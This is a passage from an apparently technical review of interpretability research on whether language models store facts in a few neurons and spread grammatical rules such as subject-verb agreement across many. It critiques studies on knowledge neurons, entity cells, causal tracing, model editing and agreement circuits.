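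The plots also give some reason to doubt that the facts were concentrated in the first place. For the French capital, the standard deviation of the scores rises to about 0.00225 in the last layers. If this is the spread across a layer's neurons, as the caption suggests, the squared scores in that layer sum to about

3,072 × 0.00225² ≈ 0.0156

The top neuron, with a score of 0.03, contributes 0.0009 to this, or about 6%. The remaining 94% comes from other neurons, many of which probably have negative scores. The same check isn't possible for agreement because the paper gives no standard deviations for it.

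The total is probably smaller for agreement partly because the test sentences are nonsense. In a footnote, Gulordava and colleagues mention that their models never ranked either form of the verb first on these sentences, and gave the highest probabilities to common words that were plausible in the gap. Their models were recurrent networks, an older design, but BERT has the same difficulty. Nothing about "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and" makes "finds" a likely next word, even if the model gives singular verbs a higher probability than plural ones. "Paris", by contrast, is the obvious completion for nearly all of the prompts about France.

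How much this matters depends on whether the scores are shares of the verb's probability or of its logit. Shares of the probability would stay low for an unlikely verb. Juneja and Agarwal write that they used the logit. But they ran EleutherAI's code, which replicates Dai and colleagues' method, and that method uses the probability, so the plotted scores may also be shares of a probability.

With either output, the score for "finds" includes everything that makes the word more likely, such as the need for a verb in the gap. Only the difference between the scores for "finds" and "find" isolates grammatical number. Juneja and Agarwal plotted the scores for both forms side by side, but they used only the scores for the correct form when comparing grammar with facts.

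Averaging is another problem. Both results appear to be averages of the top score in each sentence. The seven prompts for a capital all have the same answer, which the model predicts well. The agreement sentences have many different verbs, and their average seems to include sentences where the model gave the wrong form a higher probability. Suppose the top neuron scored 0.03 in 40% of the agreement sentences, just as it does for Paris, and close to zero in the rest because the model gave both verb forms very low probabilities. The average would be 0.012, as in the plot, even with no difference in concentration between grammar and facts.

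The comparison uses only two facts, and they are unrepresentative because both are capitals of large, famous countries. It uses 14 prompts in total, whereas *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024) averaged attribution scores over 500. Even the larger English BERT misses about half of the facts in ParaRel, so BERT probably predicts most facts less reliably than it predicts Paris and Berlin. The top scores for a less familiar fact might well be no higher than those for agreement.

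### Comparing one fact with a whole rule

Facts and grammatical rules are also different kinds of knowledge, and better statistics would not fix that problem with the comparison. That Paris is the capital of France is a single item, which a model could learn without learning any other capital. Number agreement is a rule that applies to thousands of nouns and verbs, including combinations that the model has never seen.

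"Dispersed" could therefore mean either that each decision about a verb draws on many neurons or that decisions about different verbs draw on different neurons. Top scores in single sentences are evidence only about the first meaning. Testing the second would require measuring how much the neurons overlap between agreement sentences, and Juneja and Agarwal measured overlap only for facts.

The answer can even reverse depending on how much knowledge one counts. If a model used the same 50 neurons to make every verb agree with its subject, and stored each country's capital in its own four neurons, agreement would look more dispersed than one capital but more compact than 200 capitals, which would take up 800 neurons. Both comparisons are correct, and the claim that grammar is more dispersed than facts is ambiguous between them.

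A fairer comparison would be between a rule and a relation, counting the neurons shared by all agreement sentences and those shared by all sentences about capitals. Juneja and Agarwal's overlap experiment is a start on the second count, though it covers only two countries. One could also compare individual items, since English speakers have to learn that the plural of "child" is "children" much as they learn that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If irregular plurals turned out to be as localised as capitals, the relevant contrast would be between items and rules, and grammar would look more dispersed only because more of it consists of rules.

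The paper's test also covers very little of grammar. It involves only number agreement, apparently only in English, and only in the two constructions that Gulordava and colleagues could extract. They chose long-distance cases because they wanted difficult ones. When the subject is right next to the verb, as in "The girl thinks", the model would probably be more confident and the top scores might be higher.

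### What later researchers did with the claim

No one appears to have published a replication of the comparison or a direct follow-up. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, a survey by Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023), cites the paper for its finding that middle layers handle the relation and later ones refine it into a fact, but doesn't mention the claim about grammar. The survey does conclude that linguistic knowledge is distributed over many attention heads, but this comes from other studies, and heads are a different unit from the MLP neurons that Juneja and Agarwal scored. It also notes that most research had looked at one type of knowledge at a time, and recommends studying different types together.

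More recently, in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) applied a similar method, integrated gradients, to grammar in a much larger model, Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each. They looked for neurons that help to predict whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and reported that such neurons occur in every layer, some of them highly specialised. This is weak evidence that grammar is dispersed, because their procedure picks up to 100 candidate neurons for each word class in each layer before testing them for statistical significance, so the spread across layers is partly a product of the method. They also tested no facts for comparison, and predicting a word's class is a different task from making a verb agree with its subject.

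Juneja and Agarwal left other attribution methods, and models that predict text from left to right, for future work. Niu and colleagues came closest to testing Juneja and Agarwal's claim. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar as well as facts, and traced whether English determiners are singular or plural to just two neurons in BERT.

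## Are facts concentrated in a few neurons?

If grammar is more dispersed than facts, facts must be fairly concentrated. The best-known evidence for this comes from Dai and colleagues' experiments on the smaller English BERT. They found about four knowledge neurons per fact, but that number depends partly on their filter, so the evidence for concentration is what happened when they changed those neurons.

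### Small groups of neurons that change an answer

When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average. When they doubled the neurons' activations, it rose by 31%. Making either change to neurons chosen only for high activation lowered the probability by less than 2%.

These changes are relative, so an answer's probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and BERT might well still rank that answer first. That is a large effect for one neuron in every 9,000, but most of the answer's probability remains without those neurons.

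The neurons were also fairly specific. On average, two facts shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons if their relations differed, such as a capital and a birthplace, and 1.23 if they had the same relation. Close to a third of the neurons found for one capital are therefore typically also found for another. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the method found one neuron in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Their average activation was 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on one that called it Ireland's most iconic destination.

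Dai and colleagues then collected web text for every fact. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both halves of the fact, and 0.019 on passages chosen only for mentioning the first half. But the two sets also differed in what BERT had to fill in, which was the answer itself ("Dublin") in the first set and a random word in the second. A neuron that helps produce the word "Dublin" would pass this test even if it had nothing to do with capitals.

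Similar experiments on much larger models gave stronger effects. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) used questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" The researchers located the neurons for each fact using questions about that fact alone, then zeroed both groups while the model answered the combined question. This turned 77% of right answers into wrong ones in Mistral-7B, 64% in LLaMA2-7B and 92% in LLaMA3-8B. Zeroing the same number of random neurons turned 9%, 26% and 4% of right answers wrong, respectively.

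This is better evidence than a test with reworded prompts, because the neurons mattered for a different kind of question from the one used to find them. But random neurons are a weak control, since most MLP neurons contribute little to any particular answer. A stricter control would be to zero the knowledge neurons of an unrelated fact. If that also broke most answers, the neurons would be important for answering questions in general.

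In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that matter to a fact in each of seven languages, then set those neurons' weights to zero to erase the fact. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they counted 57% of these erasures as successful, but they also counted 34% as successful when they chose the neurons at random. Their locality score, defined as the share of answers to unrelated questions that stay the same after the edit, was between 7% and 10% in the four models they tested. If the scores follow that definition, the edits also changed most answers to unrelated questions, and the lost facts may have been part of much wider damage.

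### Single neurons that identify an entity

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) make a more recent case for concentration, down to a single neuron. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they looked for neurons that respond to a particular person, place or work, whatever the prompt asks about it. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

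Dai and colleagues had kept the fact fixed and varied the wording. Yona and colleagues keep the entity fixed and vary the attribute, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They record every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name, and express it as z, the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. A neuron's score is then

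S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where both are taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. One with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 72, because it is more consistent. The neuron with the top score is the candidate cell for that entity.

Yona and colleagues applied this to 200 popular entities in seven models. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in one of the first six layers.

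They tested the candidates in two ways. In the first, they multiplied each neuron's activation by a negative number. For Barack Obama, the candidate was neuron 10941 in layer 2. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By similar criteria, 131 of the 200 candidates substantially affected recall of facts about their own entity without destabilising the model.

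Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but reversing a neuron's sign is a much harsher intervention than removing it. Suppose the Obama neuron supplies 30% of the signal that identifies Obama and other neurons supply 70%. Setting it to zero leaves 0.7 of the signal. Multiplying it by −3 turns its share from 0.3 into −0.9, which cancels the other neurons' signal too and brings the total to −0.2. The result shows that this neuron writes in a direction that matters for Obama and not for Trump, but it doesn't show how much the model depends on the neuron in normal use.

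In the second test, Yona and colleagues checked whether one neuron is enough for the model to answer a question about an entity. They replaced the name in the question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and replaced the model's internal vector at X with an average over many entities. They then set the candidate neuron to a value based on its activation when the name is present. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name in place, and counted a success if the start of the right answer was among the five most likely next tokens. Setting the right entity's neuron led to success on 63% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they either used the average vector alone or set another entity's neuron.

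This is the strongest evidence in the section that a single neuron can carry a lot of information about an entity. The result looks somewhat better than it should, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, because they tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best one. The highest strength they tried was 200 times the neuron's normal departure from the average, far beyond what ordinary text would produce.

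The ranking method also has problems. The prompts for an entity differ only in the words before its name, and those words can affect the name's last token only through attention. Their influence builds up over successive layers, so activations in the first few layers will tend to vary least, which raises those neurons' scores. Some of the concentration in early layers may therefore come from the formula. Yona and colleagues also mention using only two prompts per entity, although they list 100 possible attributes. With two prompts, a neuron can get a very high score because its two activations happen to be nearly equal.

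It is also unclear whether the neurons represent entities or words. In the full list of results, Troy shares its top neuron with Helen of Troy, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads activations at that word. However, one neuron ranked first for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and another ranked first for Paris written in several scripts. These neurons respond to more than spelling, but they may not always distinguish entities with similar names.

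The evidence is much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Candidates that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, passed the test of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing the target's neuron also reduced recall for the control entity. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the neurons for China, Italy, Berlin and George Washington failed the first test. Yona and colleagues chose popular entities, so the share that pass could be even lower for obscure ones. They acknowledge that single-neuron effects are common in Qwen2.5-7B but not universal, and that their method could miss entities that the model represents with a group of neurons.

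### Causal tracing and ROME

Other researchers have looked for facts by layer instead of by neuron. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
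2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model no longer gives "Seattle" a high probability.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one place in the model. The amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers is that place's score.

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, one high-scoring location was the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the middle layers, where MLPs contributed much more than attention. This suggested that the model looks up facts in its middle MLP layers. But to measure the effect of MLPs separately, Meng and colleagues restored windows of about ten neighbouring layers at once, so their result points to a band of layers and doesn't show how many neurons within it are important.

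They then tested the idea by editing. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the outgoing weights of a single MLP layer so that the model says, for instance, that the Space Needle is in Paris. Write mᵢ for the activation of neuron i at the last token of the subject, vᵢ for its outgoing weights and o = Σ mᵢvᵢ for the layer's present output. ROME first searches for an output o* that would make the model answer "Paris". In a simplified form, it then changes every neuron's outgoing weights by

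vᵢ ← vᵢ + (o* − o) × mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ²

Multiplying the new weights by the same activations and summing the products gives o + (o* − o) = o*. The full method adds a correction that reduces the effect on other inputs.

ROME's formula changes each neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to its activation, so editing one fact alters nearly every neuron in the layer. ROME's success suggests at most that facts are localised by layer. Although it is often cited as evidence that facts are localised, it doesn't support the idea that a fact is stored in a few neurons.

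Hase and colleagues cast doubt even on the conclusion about layers. They found that causal tracing scores were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than where tracing had located the fact. Some layers are good places to edit even for facts that tracing locates elsewhere.

This doesn't show that tracing is wrong, because tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds where the model's normal activations carry enough information to recover the answer. An edit works if it writes the new answer somewhere that later layers will read it, even if the old answer came from another layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which the model transforms its representation of an entity in several necessary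 steps and an edit can succeed at any of them, wherever the fact was stored.

### Lookups that involve many neurons

In a series of posts called *Fact Finding*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tried to explain completely, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up a fact. They chose a simple kind of fact, whether a well-known athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. It suits the purpose because nothing in an athlete's name reveals the sport, so the model must have memorised each case.

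Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 32 layers, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They found that the sport became available at the last token of the athlete's name after a handful of early MLP layers, and that later attention heads moved it to the end of the prompt. These stages were fairly clear, but the researchers could not reduce the lookup to a small set of the roughly 50,000 neurons in those MLP layers or find a simple account of how the neurons worked together. They suspected superposition, with each neuron taking part in the lookup for many athletes.

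Their failure is only suggestive, because they may have missed a simple mechanism. They also studied a different kind of answer from a capital city. There are only three possible answers for all the athletes, so a model may benefit from processing the athletes together.

The neurons found for a fact can also depend on how the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, argued that for many facts, paraphrases of the same question lead to largely different knowledge neurons. They proposed that these neurons are tied to the query rather than to the fact, and that attention helps select which ones the model uses. They called this query localisation. If they are right, each answer might depend heavily on a small group of neurons, while the fact as a whole depends on many such groups.

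The filter that Dai and colleagues used would hide this pattern, because it discards neurons that matter for only one or two wordings.

Cao and colleagues, from the same research group, call localisation from a single prompt unreliable, but their results suggest considerable overlap between the groups of neurons. Neurons found from one query per fact and language had 82% to 87% as much effect on the answers as those found from several queries, depending on the model and on whether the researchers suppressed or amplified the neurons. They also cite the research group's earlier work on "degenerate knowledge neurons", which are separate subsets of a fact's knowledge neurons that can each express the fact alone.

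### More than one route to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for this kind of redundancy among whole layers. They asked how much processing a name needs before the model can use it to answer. For example, in the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they studied which layers must process the vectors at the tokens for "Angela Merkel" for the model to answer "German".

To find where the path ends, they first take the vectors at the name after some layer and feed them unchanged to all the later layers. If the model still answers "German", the name needed no further processing after that layer. The path ends at the earliest layer where this works.

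Next, they look for layers to leave out. They run the model on a similar prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and save its activations. Then they try to jump over layers in the Merkel prompt. The skipped layers get the Gates activations, and the next layer on the path gets the Merkel vectors from just before the jump. At each step, the search takes the longest jump that preserves the right answer. In their illustration, jumping straight to layer 5 changed the answer to "English", but jumping to layer 4 kept it as "German", and from there the search could jump to layer 8.

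To find a second route, they repeated the search but let the path end anywhere in the model. They ran both searches on 2,000 prompts for each of two models, all of which the model answered correctly with a single token.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Main path: average length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main path: average final layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
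| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Second path: average length | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Second path: average final layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths count the token's initial vector, before any layer has processed it, as one step, so a typical fact needs about five layers in LLaMA and about seven in Qwen3. In most cases, no single layer was enough. For about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could also build a working hybrid by joining the beginning of the main path to the end of the second one.

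The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen3 better than LLaMA. Because numbering starts at layer 0, a path that ends at layer 4.61 could use about 5.6 layers, and the average LLaMA path uses 4.9. Two thirds of LLaMA's main paths skip no layers. LLaMA therefore uses an almost unbroken block of early layers, which is close to the older view that a model fills in facts about an entity early on.

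Hochman and colleagues conclude that facts are stored across multiple layers. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that the model needs several layers to make a fact usable. As they point out, a layer on the path might retrieve part of the answer, prepare the name for retrieval or convert the answer into a form the model can use. Only the first amounts to storing the fact. An early layer might be on the path just because it combines "Angela" and "Merkel" into one representation. About 15% of the paths needed correct information to flow from the name to later tokens as early as layer 0, which surprised Hochman and colleagues because they didn't expect the answer to be available by then.

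Each layer is also large, with an attention part and over ten thousand MLP neurons. The path would have the same length whether a fact depended on one neuron in each of five layers or on thousands, so these results are compatible with a fact that depends on only five neurons.

The second paths are harder to interpret. They show that the deeper layers can recover the answer from a name that earlier layers have hardly processed, but Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the model ever does this without intervention. A second path counts as different if it differs from the main one at all, so the two may share important layers. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how many facts the model stores twice. The depth of the second path also depends on the method. When the skipped layers got a copy of the latest Merkel vectors instead of the Gates activations, the second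 path in LLaMA ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The number of layers it needed stayed about the same, so its length seems more trustworthy than its depth. The search takes one jump at a time without trying every combination, so it may have missed other paths.

Redundancy of this kind would affect all the experiments that remove neurons. The results on the two-fact questions described above hint at it. When the models saw worked examples and wrote out their reasoning first, zeroing the knowledge neurons turned fewer right answers wrong. The share fell from 77% to 50% in Mistral-7B and from 92% to 66% in LLaMA3-8B. The researchers suggest that other components compensated for the missing neurons. But writing out the steps also gives a model more chances to retrieve each fact, which could explain the drop without any backup components.

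### Do high-scoring neurons store facts at all?

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) raises the more basic objection that the neurons Dai and colleagues' method finds may be important for an answer without storing anything about it. Balogh studied the final layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and had already identified 27 neurons in that layer that seem to control how the layer adjusts predictions in general. Some push the model towards common function words such as "the" and "and", and others suppress unlikely candidates.

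Balogh then computed integrated gradients for 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons in the layer for each. On average, 7.3 of these 20 belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. This overlap suggests that these neurons do not store individual facts, since a neuron that stored the capital of France should not also rank highly for the chemical symbol for gold.

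Unlike in BERT, zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer, by 8.0 percentage points on average and in 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh argues that attention had already brought the answer into the residual stream, and the final MLP was pushing the model away from it towards function words. On this account, the neurons get high scores because they influence the prediction, but the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

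The distinction between influence and storage is sound and applies to any attribution method. The experiment covers only 20 prompts, one model and one layer, and it provides little evidence about where GPT-2 stores facts. If early MLP layers look up the answer at the subject's tokens, attention would bring it to the end of the prompt, as Balogh observed. Balogh accepts that MLPs in the middle layers may promote correct answers and limits the claim to the MLP in the last layer.

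The result also does not carry over easily to BERT. Balogh leaves that question open, but the figures from Dai and colleagues are evidence against it. If their neurons were general controls, facts with different relations would share most of them, but they shared almost none. Two differences in method may explain why the findings differ. Balogh ranked neurons on single prompts and always kept 20, whereas Dai and colleagues kept only neurons with high positive scores across several wordings. Balogh's ranking may also have used the size of the scores regardless of sign, which would include neurons that lower the probability of the answer and would explain why removing them helped.

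### Access to an entity and the computation of its attributes

The results on entity cells and on multi-layer paths measure different things, so they need not conflict. One neuron may give the model access to an entity, while the entity's attributes depend on many layers.

In the question about Obama's spouse, for example, a neuron in layer 2 responds to the name and adds a vector to the residual stream that means "this is Barack Obama". The following layers respond by adding further information, such as his birthplace, party and wife, and attention later selects the requested attribute. Reversing the layer 2 neuron would then disrupt every fact about Obama at once, and activating it at a placeholder would bring many of them back, because the later layers would supply them in response to its vector. None of those facts would be stored in the neuron itself. Yona and colleagues interpret their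 results in roughly this way, writing that the cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits".

It is less certain whether both claims hold in the same model. Both teams studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, where four fifths of facts had a second path but only 5 of 200 entities had a neuron that passed both of Yona and colleagues' tests. Both teams also studied Qwen3-8B, where the evidence for entity cells was again weaker than in Qwen2.5-7B. So concentrated access may be limited to some models, or to their most familiar entities, while the need for several layers looks more general. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the facts that a single cell can restore are also the ones with short paths.

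The knowledge neurons in BERT belong to another stage. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the gap where the model produces its answer, and most of the ones they found were in the top layers. Yona and colleagues measured at the entity's name and found theirs near the bottom. A fact could therefore involve one important neuron when the model recognises the entity, thousands when it looks up the attribute, and a handful when it promotes the answer word. Juneja and Agarwal used a replication of Dai and colleagues' method, so their scores for facts probably describe only the last of these stages. We can infer little from how concentrated those scores are about how many neurons the model needed to find the answer.

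## Is grammar spread across many neurons?

Grammar can be more dispersed than facts only if each grammatical decision, or grammar as a whole, depends on many neurons. Most of the evidence concerns number agreement. The rule is simple, and researchers can change the subject from singular to plural while keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

### Early searches for agreement neurons

The first results came from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. Lakretz and colleagues (2019) ablated units and found some responsible for number agreement. Durrani and colleagues (2020) used probes to find subsets of units that predicted performance on tasks such as labelling each word's part of speech. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) describes such work as a move from distributed representations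 towards sparse components with identifiable functions.

Finlayson and colleagues (2021) studied subject-verb agreement with causal mediation analysis, which resembles activation patching from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used similar counterfactual interventions to study what proportion of a model's neurons encode agreement. They concluded that agreement neurons are sparser in models that fill in blanks, like BERT, than in models that predict text from left to right.

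Mueller and colleagues also found that some neurons in multilingual BERT strongly increased the model's preference for the grammatical verb, but many more slightly reduced it. The overall preference for the right form was therefore weak, which could mislead anyone who looks only at the total. They suggest that the neurons with the weak opposing effect may specialise in other things, such as which words often occur together. These results count against the idea that agreement in BERT is spread thinly over the whole network. But they compare one kind of language model with another, so they don't show whether factual knowledge is even sparser.

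Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a more extreme case in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In the layer 13 MLP, neuron 2069 contributed more than any other neuron to the choice between singular and plural verbs. Positive activations promoted plural verbs and suppressed singular ones, and negative activations did the reverse. Other influential neurons behaved similarly, so the model probably didn't rely on this neuron alone.

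### Units that respond to ungrammatical sentences

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested all 67 BLiMP sets, which cover much more than agreement, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used the activation contrast borrowed from neuroscience. Their units are residual-stream coordinates, not MLP neurons. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers with 1,600 coordinates each, or 76,800 units.

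For each BLiMP set, they ran the model on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and recorded the absolute value of each unit's activation at the last token. They then kept the 1% of units that best distinguished the two groups, which is 768 units in GPT-2 XL and between 675 and 1,310 in the other models.

To check whether the selected units were stable, they split each set of 1,000 sentence pairs in half and selected units separately from each half. Averaged over the seven models, the two selections overlapped by between 63% and 95%, depending on the phenomenon. Random selections would overlap by 1%. When they split the sentences into five groups of 200 pairs, the share of units that appeared in all five selections was lower, between 21% and 84%. Some of that drop is unavoidable because a unit had to be selected five times, each time using fewer sentences.

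As a control, they repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, so the method doesn't simply pick the same unusually active units every time. The control can't rule out that some units respond to a particular word. If every grammatical sentence in a set contained "only" and every ungrammatical one contained "even", a unit that responds to "only" would be picked in both halves of the real data but not in the control. Better evidence is that the units found for subject-verb agreement in BLiMP overlapped more than expected by chance with those found in three other collections of sentences, including the real sentences from which Gulordava and colleagues made their nonsense versions.

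It is less clear what the units do. The subject is plural in both "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", so a unit that records only the subject's number would have the same activation in both, and this method would miss it. The method is more likely to find units that respond to a mismatch between subject and verb after the verb appears. Those units might contribute little to choosing the verb.

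### What removing a fixed percentage can show

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then zeroed the selected units and tested the models on sentence pairs they hadn't used for selection. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed a random 1% of units. Guessing gets half of the pairs right, so a model with 80% accuracy would drop only 30 points if it were reduced to guessing.

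The fall in accuracy varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average fall would be about 3.9 points. Across the 67 phenomena, there was no significant relationship between how consistently the method selected the same units and how much accuracy fell without them.

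Because the cut-off is fixed at 1%, every rule gets 768 units in GPT-2 XL, whether it depends on three or 10,000. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did repeat the experiment with two other percentages, however, which gives a rough ablation curve:

| Share of units removed | Number in GPT-2 XL | Average fall in accuracy, selected units | Average fall, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 384 | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
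| 1% | 768 | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% | 3,840 | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

The top 0.5% of units accounts for about 70% of the damage done by the top 1%, so the highest-ranked units matter more than the next group, which is some evidence of concentration. Testing smaller sets, of perhaps 10 or 50 units, would show whether the effect comes from a handful of units or from several hundred. At 5%, random units do almost as much damage as the selected ones, so most of the loss probably reflects general harm to the model.

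The gap also narrows under mean ablation, which lowered performance by 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues used one average over all units in all layers, not each unit's own average, so the result is hard to interpret.

Counting residual-stream coordinates can also count the same coordinate more than once. A coordinate that distinguishes the two kinds of sentence after layer 30 will often still do so after layer 31, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues count that as two units. In principle, the 768 units in GPT-2 XL could be 16 coordinates, each counted in all 48 layers. The number of distinct coordinates is presumably higher than 16, but it could be far below 768.

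### How few neurons are enough for agreement?

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for a small set of MLP neurons that could account for subject-verb agreement. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of 8,192 MLP neurons, or 131,072 in all. Their main test used sentences like "The key to the cabinet is", where a phrase separates the subject from the verb.

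They measured agreement by a gap, averaged over sentences:

G = log(probability of the right verb form / probability of the wrong one)

In the intact model, G was 3.48. If the logs are natural, the right form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. For each proposed group of components, Yao and colleagues measured how much of the gap disappeared when they replaced the group's activations with their averages. They also measured how far the preference moved when they instead used activations from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number, such as "The keys to the cabinet".

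necessity = (G − G with averages) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with swapped activations) / (G − G with the opposite subject)

Sufficiency is 100% if swapping the group's activations has as much effect as changing the subject. The rest of the model keeps running during the swap, so this test is less demanding than silencing everything else and checking whether the group can do the task alone.

Yao and colleagues ended up with 18 neurons and one attention head. Averaging these components reduced G from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping them moved G to −2.29, so the model now ranked the wrong verb for the input sentence above the correct one. Changing the subject itself moves G to −3.48, so sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

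Ten of the circuit's neurons activate strongly at the subject when it is plural. The attention head carries the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Eight more neurons act at that position, some promoting the correct verb form and others opposing it.

The circuit worked on more than one template. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. It also worked across relative clauses, as in "The guard that liked the doctor", and with nouns and verbs that Yao and colleagues hadn't used to find it. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". This suggests that some of the later neurons depend on the kind of word that comes before the verb.

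The figure of 18 neurons needs some qualification. The attention head alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, so intervening only on the head produces most of the circuit's measured effect. Yao and colleagues also chose the circuit partly by hand. They collected 21 candidate neurons and dropped three that made little difference, and they don't claim to have found the smallest or best set. They left out the first layer's MLP at the subject because removing it damaged the model in general, although they think it may construct the number signal. Neurons at the preposition and a second attention head also carry some of the signal.

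In another test, they compared the 16 highest-ranked neurons with the top 1,024, combining each set with the relevant attention heads. With all 1,024, necessity was 98% and sufficiency 99%. The top 16 accounted for 52% of what the 1,024 added to necessity beyond the heads alone, and 65% of what they added to sufficiency. Agreement in this model therefore depends heavily on a few neurons, but also to some extent on hundreds of others. A researcher might report anywhere from 16 neurons to about a thousand, depending on whether the aim is to explain half of the neurons' effect or nearly all of it.

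This may help explain why circuits for the same task vary so much in size. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues examined the neurons in a 500-node circuit for the same kind of sentence. Some had recognisable grammatical roles, including one that activates before forms of "be" in several languages. Five hundred nodes are a small fraction of a large model but many more than 18, and neither number is the true size of the mechanism.

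Yao and colleagues checked their ranking with integrated gradients, the method behind Juneja and Agarwal's claim, which makes their results particularly relevant to it. They used the gap between the right and wrong verb as the output and the opposite-number sentence as the baseline, so the scores reflect grammatical number. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35. They did not use BERT or test facts, but this method's scores for grammar can clearly be concentrated in a few neurons.

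### The number of neurons changes during training

Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so Yao and colleagues could track how the circuit formed. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Its accuracy on their test was 99.0% at that point and 94.8% at the end of training.

Agreement was dispersed across neurons when the model first learned it and became more concentrated later, with little change in performance. At step 2,000, the top 16 neurons accounted for only 12% of what the larger pool added to necessity and 18% of what it added to sufficiency, compared with 52% and 65% at the end of training.

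The trend wasn't steady. At each saved step, Yao and colleagues estimated how many neurons at the subject were needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. In Pythia-1B, the number was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410M, the number usually fell and then levelled off about halfway through training. In two of those runs it rose sharply, at about the same time as prediction error suddenly jumped.

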